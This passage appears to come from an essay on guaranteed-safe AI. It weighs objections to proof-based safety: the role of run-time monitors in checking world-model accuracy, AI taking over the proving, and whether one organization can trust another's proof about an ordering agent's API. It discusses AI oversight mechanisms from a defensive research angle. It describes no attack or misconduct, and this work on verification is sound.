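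Hatfield-Dodds also said that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor checks that condition. The objection does show that the proof isn't enough by itself. The monitor also has to detect a mismatch between the model and the world early enough for the backup to work.

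Dickson predicted that AI would provide major help only with superintelligence, if at all. Later events have partly undercut this prediction, as ARIA canceled its specialized AI work because general models were improving so quickly. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and expected the models and specifications to be the hard part. In a 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI program, Ammann likewise expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and makes tools for auditing them a main area of work.

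The thesis takes up another of Dickson's objections, that a person shown a proof about a machine can't easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them. The ordering agent's operator has the same problem when a supplier sends a proof that API X never duplicates an order, because the proof may be about a different version of the software from the one answering the calls. In an earlier reply, Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The thesis says that existing methods need further work before one organization can rely on another's proof.
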